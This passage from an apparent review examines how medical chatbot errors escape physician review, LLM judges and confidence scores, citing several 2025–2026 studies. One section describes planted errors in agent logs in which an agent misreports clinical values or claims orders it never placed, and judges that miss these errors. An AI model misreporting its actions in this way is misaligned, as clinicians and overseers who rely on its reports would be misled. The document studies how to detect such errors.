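The counts in the bottom row are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have rated its source more generously, so the table doesn't establish that the citations caused the change. It does suggest that glancing at a reference and finding it relevant does little to protect a reviewer from a wrong answer.

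### What makes reviewers miss more

Trust is part of the reason experts miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers but still large, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

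The radiologists were reading images rather than text, and the product was fictional. Still, the study's design resembles the review of a good chatbot, where reviewers see a long run of correct answers before a wrong one. Improving the model could therefore make the remaining errors harder to notice.

People also follow bad advice from other people, so distrusting machines wouldn't solve this. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it had the AI label. Asking the model to explain itself isn't a reliable fix either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis,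 even though the explanations contained errors.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the evidence mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In the Pakistani trial, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than twice the five minutes assumed above, and the faulty recommendations still misled them.

Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with patients, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. It did little better than chance, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But this test measured whether the notes differed in general, so it could easily miss a few wrong statements that physicians had accepted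 among many notes.

### What physicians add

Human review still removes many errors. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This task suits a human reviewer because a clinician who was at the consultation knows what happened. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details, which are small edits that can matter greatly to the patient.

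Physicians can also notice what an answer leaves out. A clinician who reads "I have a terrible headache" will want to know how suddenly it started. But omissions are hard to spot in a finished draft, as *For the record* notes. Physicians are more likely to catch them if they first decide what a good answer must contain, as they did when writing the HealthBench rubrics. This takes longer than skimming a draft, but the draft is less likely to shape the reviewer's opinion.

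Physicians may also review better when a warning shows them which answers need closer checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light relied on LLM judges, so it would share their blind spots.

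Whether physicians can improve a model's answers depends on the model. The Decoder reports that doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but that by April 2025 unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. These are OpenAI's own results, graded by GPT-4.1. *AI Consilium* describes a similar pattern in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, where physicians working with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources but didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

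Even the grader in HealthBench depends on physicians, who wrote its criteria and provided the ratings OpenAI used to check it. Researchers who build automated detectors also need physicians' labels to check them, and often to set a threshold. Labeling is probably a better use of scarce expert time than reading live answers one by one, because correcting a draft helps one patient, while researchers can test any number of detectors on the 840 texts that Aali and colleagues' physicians graded.

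## Why LLM judges leave errors hidden

When a second language model judges the answers, its output doesn't show how many errors it missed. An LLM judge is still the obvious way to save physicians' time, since it is cheap and fast and its verdicts often match a physician's.

### How to prompt a judge

A developer writes fixed instructions, and a program inserts each question and answer into them. In the simplest version, the judge gets nothing else, so it has to rely on its own medical knowledge. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tells the model that the answer may or may not be hallucinated and asks it to decide using its "best judgment".

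Other prompts include a reference answer. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, has the judge check only whether the model's answer means the same thing as the reference. That works for test sets, but a new question from a patient comes without a reference. Rubrics like those in HealthBench give the judge some guidance, but not a full answer.

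*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a longer prompt. It told the judge to act as a medical expert, defined "correct" and "incorrect" with examples, supplied a reference answer as a guide, and let the judge abstain if it lacked the expertise.

LLM judges are appealing because they make large evaluations possible with few resources. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, collected 32,112 verdicts for a study with one author and no funding. A physician spending five minutes on each would have needed about 2,700 hours. Judges also do well on narrow tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured work such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and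 reports.

### Errors that the judge shares

Without a reference, a judge can recognise a mistake only if its training points to a different answer. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the judge labelled an answer correct even though it gave a viral infection of the pancreas as the primary cause of type 1 diabetes. The real cause is an autoimmune attack on the cells that make insulin.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. One LLM judge would make 10 of the same mistakes itself, so it misses those and catches the other 90. A second judge would make 60 of them and catches 40. For now, assume that neither judge flags a correct answer.

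| | Judge sharing 10% | Judge sharing 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 90 | 40 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 60 |
| Reported error rate | 9% | 4% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |

The worse judge makes the system look safer. A developer who picked the judge with the more flattering result would pick the wrong one.

Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way. A rival system might have only 80 wrong answers, of which the 60% judge shares 10%. That judge would report an error rate of 7.2% for the rival and 4% for the original system, although the rival makes fewer errors. If the developer of the original system then corrected every answer this judge flagged, the judge would report no errors, although 60 would remain.

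Real judges also flag some correct answers, which can make the estimated error rate right by accident. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a judge that missed 60 of them and wrongly flagged 60 correct answers would flag 100 in total. The estimated error rate would be 10%, which is correct, but 60 of the 100 flagged answers would be fine and 60 wrong answers would still get through.

The 60% is an assumption, and the true overlap depends on the models and the questions. Pandit and colleagues built a test set that gives some idea of how easily models share a mistake. They had a language model write 10,000 plausible wrong answers to biomedical questions with known answers. Gemma 2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 then each chose between the wrong answer and the correct one. For roughly 36% of the wrong answers, all three models chose wrongly. The share was highest, at 41%, for answers that left out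 essential information.

The researchers kept rewriting wrong answers that fooled nobody, so the set contains far more convincing errors than an ordinary batch would. The 36% figure therefore doesn't measure how many natural errors models share. Tan and colleagues found that one pair of models had few self-consistent errors in common.

The best judge in the test reached an F1 score of 0.625 on the answers that fooled all three models. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. If half the answers in such a test are wrong, a program that flags every answer scores 0.667. Giving the judges relevant medical knowledge and allowing "not sure" as a verdict improved scores by up to 38%. The judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and current models may well do better.

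### Fluent and familiar text

Judges also respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is right. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, cite studies in which judges favoured longer answers, well-formatted answers and answers without expressions of uncertainty. The last preference is worrying in medicine because a judge could score a careful answer that admits doubt below a confident wrong one. The evidence on length is mixed. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found a preference for long answers and a 2025 study that found none.

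Models may also favour their own answers. Philipp and colleagues tested this with 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from German medical flashcards. Five models answered every question, and nine models, including those five, judged all the answers. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured another model from their own family, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

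A model probably favours its own wrong answers because it makes the same factual errors when judging as when answering. A model that fills a gap with the wrong drug will tend to mark that drug correct when it sees it again. A preference for its own style is a less likely explanation, because the answers were single words or short terms, which leave little room for a recognisable style. Some of the difference may also be general leniency. The comparison was with other judges' verdicts on the same answers, so a model that was lenient towards all answers would also seem to favour its own.

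The pattern isn't universal. Qwen3-4B judged its own answers 4.4 points more harshly, and Ghafouri found that an apparent preference for agents from the judge's own family disappeared after accounting for error type. Using a judge from a different family is still a simple precaution.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

Giving the judge a reference answer should solve the problem of shared beliefs, because the judge no longer has to know the answer itself. Lee and colleagues tested whether judges follow the reference. They took general-knowledge and science questions, none specifically medical, and replaced the correct reference with a false one. For instance, they changed the reference from "volcanoes" to "glaciers" for a question about what makes up Iceland. A judge that follows its instructions should then reject "volcanoes" and accept "glaciers".

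Many judges didn't follow the reference when it was false. On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% when the false reference was plausible, and from 98.5% to 49.8% when it was a random term of the same kind. In most of its failures, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the reference, which is a false alarm and not a hidden error. An error becomes hidden when the judge passes an answer that the reference contradicts. The table shows the share of contradicted answers that each judge passed on the science questions, using plausible false references or answers.

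| Judge | True reference, false answer | False reference, true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.6% |

The answers in both columns contradict the reference, so a perfect judge would pass none of them. The right-hand column is higher for every model because the answers there match what the judge learned in training.

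In medicine, a judge trained mostly on older text might accept an answer recommending routine hydrocortisone for anaphylaxis, even when the reference is the 2021 guideline that reversed this advice. Lee and colleagues found the effect strongest for long-stable facts and weakest for facts that change quickly. It is probably also strong for advice that stood for many years before a guideline reversed it.

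Changing the instructions helped only partly. With random replacements, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning did help a little with plausible replacements. GPT-5, a stronger model, never lost more than 3 points on any dataset, but it still passed up to 8.2% of contradicted answers.

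Answer keys contain mistakes, as Fox and colleagues found in clinical notes, so a judge that ignored a wrong key would sometimes be right. But the developer can't tell from the verdict whether the judge used the reference or what it learned in training.

### Planted errors in patient records

Ghafouri's experiment provides the most detailed evidence on which medical errors judges miss. In it, agents (language models that act through software) looked up laboratory results and placed orders in a simulated hospital record system. The experiment used tasks from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 written by physicians, and added 15 about replacing magnesium or potassium.

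Ghafouri started with 193 trajectories (logs of an agent's steps and final answer) that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. He then made copies and inserted one error into each, producing 416 faulty trajectories with eight types of error. Six open-weight judges from the Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma families rated the originals and the copies separately. The main measure was how much more often a judge flagged the faulty copies than their originals. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

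The judges' performance depended most on how much evidence they received. With only the task and the final answer, they scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct trajectories. They could not have detected most of the errors from the final answer, because an agent can skip a blood test and still write the same closing message. Adding the agent's actions helped, and adding the data returned by the record system raised the score by another 0.39 and cut false alarms to 7%.

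Giving judges access to the patient record therefore helps with part of the problem. But also giving them the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance, and their score on misreported clinical values dropped by 0.18. They may have accepted the agent's account instead of checking the record.

The next table shows the share of each error type caught when the judges had everything, including that reasoning.

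| Planted error | Number | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
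| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Misreported values account for about 39 of the 56 errors that the majority missed. Sometimes the judge detected the error but still passed the trajectory. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge's explanation stated that the reported value contradicted the record.

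Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma, the medically tuned version of Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Pandit and colleagues also found that general models detected medical errors better than medically tuned ones.

Combining the rule-based checker with the majority of judges raised detection from 87% to 97%. The checker had no rule for wrong codes, while the judges were poor at noticing that an agent had ignored a result. Both methods missed about a dozen planted errors. The table implies that these were all misreported values, since one method or the other caught every error of every other type.

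The 97% probably overstates the checker's performance. Ghafouri chose the original trajectories partly because they passed the checker, so it could not raise a false alarm on them. The planted errors were also of known types, and several matched the checker's rules directly. An error nobody had thought of would be harder to catch. Still, the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 trajectories with a skipped laboratory check, so a rule written to detect skipped checks caught errors that the grader missed.

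If 1% of trajectories were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty.

### Panels of judges

Taking a vote among several judges helps less when they miss the same errors. A strict majority of Ghafouri's six judges caught 87% of the errors. Based on the judges' individual sensitivities, a majority would have caught about 95% if they had missed errors independently. On the paired measure, combining all six raised the score from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85. Ghafouri concludes that the judges' errors largely overlap.

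The table also shows that majority voting caught 90% of the orders that an agent reported but never placed, compared with 80% for the average judge, but only 35% of misreported values, compared with 49%. Voting amplifies whatever most judges tend to do, so it improves detection when they are usually right and reduces it when they usually make the same mistake.

Philipp and colleagues searched possible panels drawn from seven judges. The best panel had five members, and its kappa for agreement with physicians was 0.695, compared with 0.694 for its strongest member alone. *AI Consilium* cites Williams and colleagues' comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which panels also improved agreement only slightly.

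These results come mostly from small or older models, and the errors of today's strongest systems might overlap less. But a unanimous panel is still weaker evidence than it seems, because six votes based on the same false belief count for little more than one.

### How agreement with physicians can mislead

People usually defend an LLM judge by saying it agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another. Philipp and colleagues found this for their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash. On 200 questions that ten physicians had all rated, its verdict matched the physicians' consensus for 87.8% of answers (kappa 0.694). A single physician matched the consensus of the other nine for 88.3% (kappa 0.709).

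The physicians were more cautious than the judges, however. They could abstain if they lacked the expertise, and their median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, gave a definite verdict on every answer. When a physician abstains, the organisers know to find someone else, but a judge's wrong verdicts look the same as its right ones, so the organisers have no reason to call a physician. The study doesn't show that more abstention would have caught the judges' mistakes, since a judge could abstain on questions it would have judged correctly and still give wrong verdicts on others.

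Average agreement also gives every answer the same weight. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 10 of those could seriously hurt someone. A judge that misses only those 10 errors and gets every other answer right agrees with physicians 99% of the time and has a kappa of 0.94. In a less extreme real case, MedGemma had a false alarm rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 78% but missed four of nine overdoses.

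Kouzy and colleagues' validation of their LLM judge shows how a reasonable headline figure can hide leniency. The researchers wrote questions as patients might ask them, some favouring unproven cancer treatments or doubting proven ones. GPT-5-mini then scored the chatbots' replies on a 12-point safety rubric and rated each conversation Strong, Moderate or Weak. To check the judge, two medically trained annotators scored 88 pilot conversations and settled their disagreements.

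The judge rated 61 of the 88 conversations Strong, the top rating, but the humans rated only 42 that way. The judge therefore gave the top rating to at least 19 of the 46 conversations that the humans rated lower. The judge and the humans disagreed on 24 conversations in total, so in most of the disagreements the judge's higher rating hid problems.

The judge's agreement with the annotators averaged 86.2% across the parts of the rubric, but that figure counts the judge as right if it matched either annotator, which gives it two chances whenever they disagree. On the accuracy of the evidence, the judge matched one annotator 64.8% of the time and the other 62.5%, but matched at least one of them 80.7% of the time. Its kappa against the settled scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.56.

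The sample provided almost no evidence about the most serious errors, because the humans rated only two of the 88 conversations Weak. Even if the judge caught both, its true sensitivity to such conversations could be as low as 22%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. In the main study, the judge rated 9.8% of 1,272 conversations Weak, and Kouzy and colleagues acknowledge that this is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate. Their comparison of question phrasings is more reliable, provided the judge was equally lenient with each phrasing.

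Agreement with clinicians also varies by criterion. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the best judge reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A judge that agrees with clinicians on one criterion therefore needs a separate test on each of the others, ideally with enough dangerous errors in the sample to measure how many it misses.

### Training a judge on synthetic errors

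Dangerous errors are rare in ordinary samples, but a language model can generate as many as a researcher wants. MedVAL uses these generated errors, without physicians' labels, to train a judge that checks whether a text is consistent with its source, such as a radiology report or the transcript of a consultation. Aali and colleagues tested the method on their 840 physician-graded texts.

One model, usually GPT-4o, writes a clean text and a corrupted version at a random level of severity $d$: 0 for no risk, 0.33 for low, 0.67 for moderate and 1 for high. A validator, also GPT-4o by default, reads both and estimates their severity as $v_c$ for the clean text and $v_e$ for the corrupted one. The method then measures how well the two steps agree:

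$$M = 1 - \frac{v_c^2 + (v_e - d)^2 + (v_e - v_c - d)^2}{6}$$

It keeps only examples with $M$ of at least 0.9 and trains the judge to reproduce the validator's estimates. The filter is reasonable because a model told to insert a serious error sometimes fails to do so, but it can't distinguish that failure from a real error that the validator missed. If the corrupted text has a moderate-risk error and the validator detects no error, $M$ is 0.85 and the filter removes the example from the training set. If the validator rates the error as low-risk, $M$ is 0.96 and the example stays in with a label that counts as safe. In both cases, the judge doesn't learn to flag errors that GPT-4o misses.

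MedVAL improved weak judges substantially. The average F1 score for separating safe from unsafe texts rose from 66% to 83%. Much of this gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, whose sensitivity to unsafe texts rose from 8.6% to 91.9%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 4% to 44%. Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, ended with a sensitivity of 83.9% and a false alarm rate of 24.8%.

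The strongest model, GPT-4o, gained less. MedVAL training raised its F1 score for assigning one of four risk levels from 54.5% to 58.7%, and Aali and colleagues report that it did no worse than a single physician on the 90 texts with several raters. When GPT-4o judged only whether a text was safe, training lowered its false alarm rate from 13.9% to 9.4%. Its sensitivity also fell, from 83.5% to 79.2%, which means it passed about one in five unsafe texts, up from about one in six.

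## Stated confidence and token probabilities

A developer can also look for errors without a second model, using two signals from the model that wrote the answer. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the text it produced. Both signals need only one answer, so they take very little compute.

### What the two numbers measure

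Stated confidence is ordinary text, so it works with any chatbot. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, showed each model its own answer and asked it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This is close to using the model as its own judge, although the final decision depends on whether the score passes a threshold. The model writes the score one token at a time, like any other text, so "95" may reflect how people usually express confidence more than the actual chance of a mistake.

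Token probabilities come from a calculation that the model performs anyway. Suppose a question offers four doses of adrenaline for an adult with anaphylaxis, and the model must reply with a letter. A program can read the probability of each letter and divide it by their total, so that the four add up to 1. *HealthContradict* does this for yes/no medical questions. Three models might give these results:

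| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 micrograms | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B: 500 micrograms (correct) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| C: 1 milligram | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| D: 5 milligrams | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.36 | 1.27 | 0.36 |

The simplest score is the probability of the chosen letter. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the options. If option $k$ has probability $q_k$, then

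$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

With four options, entropy is 0 when one of them has all the probability and 2 bits when all four are equally likely.

A detector that flagged every answer with a letter probability below 0.90 would pass Model 1, raise a false alarm on Model 2 and pass Model 3's tenfold underdose. Entropy wouldn't help, because it is the same for Models 1 and 3. Both scores measure how strongly a model prefers an answer, so they miss errors the model strongly prefers, including many self-consistent ones.

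### Nine models on licensing questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Nine models each gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its letter. Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o.

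The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability, which did better for all nine models. (The abstract gives a slightly different range for stated confidence, 0.52 to 0.68.)

The last three columns below describe token probability at the threshold that gave the largest difference between sensitivity and false alarm rate.

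| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 87% | 21% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 90% | 34% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 83% | 29% | 43% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 73% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 81% | 40% | 53% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 74% | 38% | 57% |
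| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 71% | 36% | 55% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 88% | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 63% | 34% | 55% |

For GPT-4o, 98% of the answers above the threshold were correct, but 13% of its wrong answers were also above it. The detector would flag about 240 of GPT-4o's roughly 277 wrong answers and leave about 36 among the roughly 1,800 answers it passed. It would also flag about 470 correct answers. The detector is useful, but a system that withheld every flagged answer would leave 28% of the questions unanswered.

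These figures are probably a little optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to report the results. GPT-4o's threshold was also so high that it rounds to 100%.

Entropy over the options did about as well as the probability of the chosen letter, with an AUROC of 0.87 for both on GPT-4o. Changing the prompt made little difference. Token probability did worse for small models on questions from mainland China, with an AUROC of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. It generally worked best for the models that made the fewest mistakes.

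### How little stated confidence changed

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in stated confidence. The researchers took 655 licensing questions from five specialties, had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, and gave all 1,965 versions to 12 models. The prompt asked for a confidence score for every option, with the scores adding up to 100%.

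Average confidence across the models was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Four of the 12 models were more confident when they were wrong. According to the abstract, GPT-4o had the largest gap between right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points, although the paper's table implies 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o's scores varied by about 15 points among right answers and among wrong ones, so a gap of 5.4 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60 if the scores followed a bell curve.

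A threshold on stated confidence scores misses most errors. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that, on the Chinese nursing licence examination, GPT-4o gave a high confidence score to 67 of its 71 wrong answers, and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave one to 30 of its 32.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models seem to state their confidence more usefully. Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

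*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that low calibration error doesn't mean a detector can find mistakes. Boie and colleagues also write that a calibration error of 0.10 implies at least one "confidently wrong" decision in ten. That doesn't follow, because a model that always stated 90% confidence and was always right would also have a calibration error of 0.10.

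*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on 52 difficult cases, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses, and asked it for a probability for every option. It got 40 right, and its stated probabilities separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.872. All 23 answers with a stated probability of at least 0.90 were correct, so flagging every answer below that threshold would have caught all 12 errors, but it would also have flagged 17 of the 40 correct answers.

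Omar and colleagues also asked for a probability for every option, so that format alone probably doesn't explain the better result. Model size may matter more. Two small current models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, got the same instructions as GPT-6 Sol and reached AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.62 on these cases.

The GPT-6 Sol result comes from a small sample, and even 23 correct answers out of 23 are compatible with a true error rate of about 12%. Most of the cases were published reports that the model may have seen in training. A larger test by Madrid-García (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, is probably a better guide, with an AUROC of 0.768 on 915 diagnostic cases.

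Models are still poor at recognising that none of the options is right. The rheumatology test included 18 further cases where the list didn't contain the correct diagnosis. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it. In *Jev in Medicine*, GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was the correct answer.

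Token probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) measured confidence from the first token of each reply and had to exclude DeepSeek-R1-7B from this analysis because its first token was part of the reasoning. Using the probability of the final answer letter instead doesn't fully solve the problem. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the model will give B a probability near 1 even if it switched between B and C earlier.

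### From one letter to a paragraph

Patients don't ask for a letter, and scoring a sentence means combining many probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, given the question and the tokens before it. The sequence probability of an answer with $n$ tokens is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This number shrinks as an answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a 20-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.67 and a 100-token answer 0.13, although the model was equally sure of each word. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

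$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

It is 1 when every token was certain and rises as the tokens become less predictable. Both answers above have a perplexity of 1.02.

Averaging can also hide one doubtful word among many safe ones. If the model gave a dose in the 100-token answer a probability of only 0.40, the perplexity would rise from 1.02 to 1.03, a change too small to detect with any practical threshold. Even on the licensing questions, where the reply was only two short sentences, perplexity did worse than the probability of the letter. For Llama 3.1-70b, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the letter.

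Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty even within a single medical term. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a term it wrote in five tokens. The model was very unsure of the first token, "Ant", but the rest of the term was easy to predict from there, so the average probability was 0.754. For example, if the first token had a probability of 0.05, an average of 0.93 across the other four would produce that score.

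Ren and colleagues compared 27 confidence methods on models' free-text diagnoses. With Llama 3.1, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.766 on licensing questions but 0.501, about chance, on a set of synthetic patient cases. Stated confidence did better than token-based methods on the synthetic cases and on real consultations, but worse on the licensing questions. The advantage of token probability in multiple-choice tests therefore doesn't carry over reliably to free text. Outside medicine, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the performance of such methods depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

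These scores also depend on wording, such as whether an answer says "adrenaline" or "epinephrine". *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* uses the inverse of perplexity as one of several scores and warns that it may reflect fluency without guaranteeing correctness. Entropy over meanings is meant to separate content from wording, but it requires repeated sampling.

### Scoring a diagnosis with another model's probabilities

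When a provider hides its model's probabilities, a developer can have a different model score the finished text. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 392 published cases. GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had each suggested up to ten diagnoses per case, and physicians had marked which were correct. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the case description followed by "The final diagnosis is", then computed the perplexity of each suggested diagnosis. This score, which they call conditional perplexity, measures how predictable the diagnosis is given the case.

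Correct diagnoses had a median score of 43.3, compared with 133.3 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was 0.666. Within a list, the correct diagnosis scored better than the average of the wrong ones about 90% of the time, but a few very unlikely suggestions can push that average up. The correct diagnosis scored better than the best-scoring wrong one in only about a quarter of the lists.

Sorting GPT-4's lists of diagnoses by conditional perplexity would have made their order worse. GPT-4 put a correct diagnosis first in 214 (63%) of the 340 lists that contained one. Sorting by conditional perplexity would have done so in 24%.

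Much of the signal may also come from how the diagnosis is worded. A model using only features such as the length of the diagnosis, how common its words were and whether they appeared in the case description reached an AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.671 for conditional perplexity in the same analysis. In one case, "soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 12.2 and "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0, although physicians accepted both as correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B is very small, and a larger model might do better.

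### Training after pretraining

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in text, which encourages probabilities that match how often each token follows. Developers then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. This can push almost all the probability onto one answer, even when the model is often wrong. Boie and colleagues warn that such training may disturb calibration, although they didn't test this.

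Later training may harm error detection less than it harms calibration. If it raised every probability but kept the answers in the same order, AUROC would stay the same and the developer would only need a higher threshold. The thresholds near 100% in the licensing test are consistent with this, but Bentegeac and colleagues didn't compare models before and after the extra training. A developer should recheck the threshold whenever the model changes.

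### Which providers expose probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) did so with two recent models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. Access to commercial models is less dependable. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither provided token probabilities. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* obtained probabilities for up to 20 tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but had to estimate them by repeated sampling for GPT-5, Gemini, Claude 3 and Mistral-Large.

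Whether OpenAI returns token probabilities seems to depend on the model and its settings. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, its reasoning models have not returned them since o1-preview. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching reasoning off, but getting an empty list when also requesting output in a fixed format. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that, with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 returned them but GPT-5.4-mini did not. These user reports may already be out of date, so a developer needs to test the exact model and settings.

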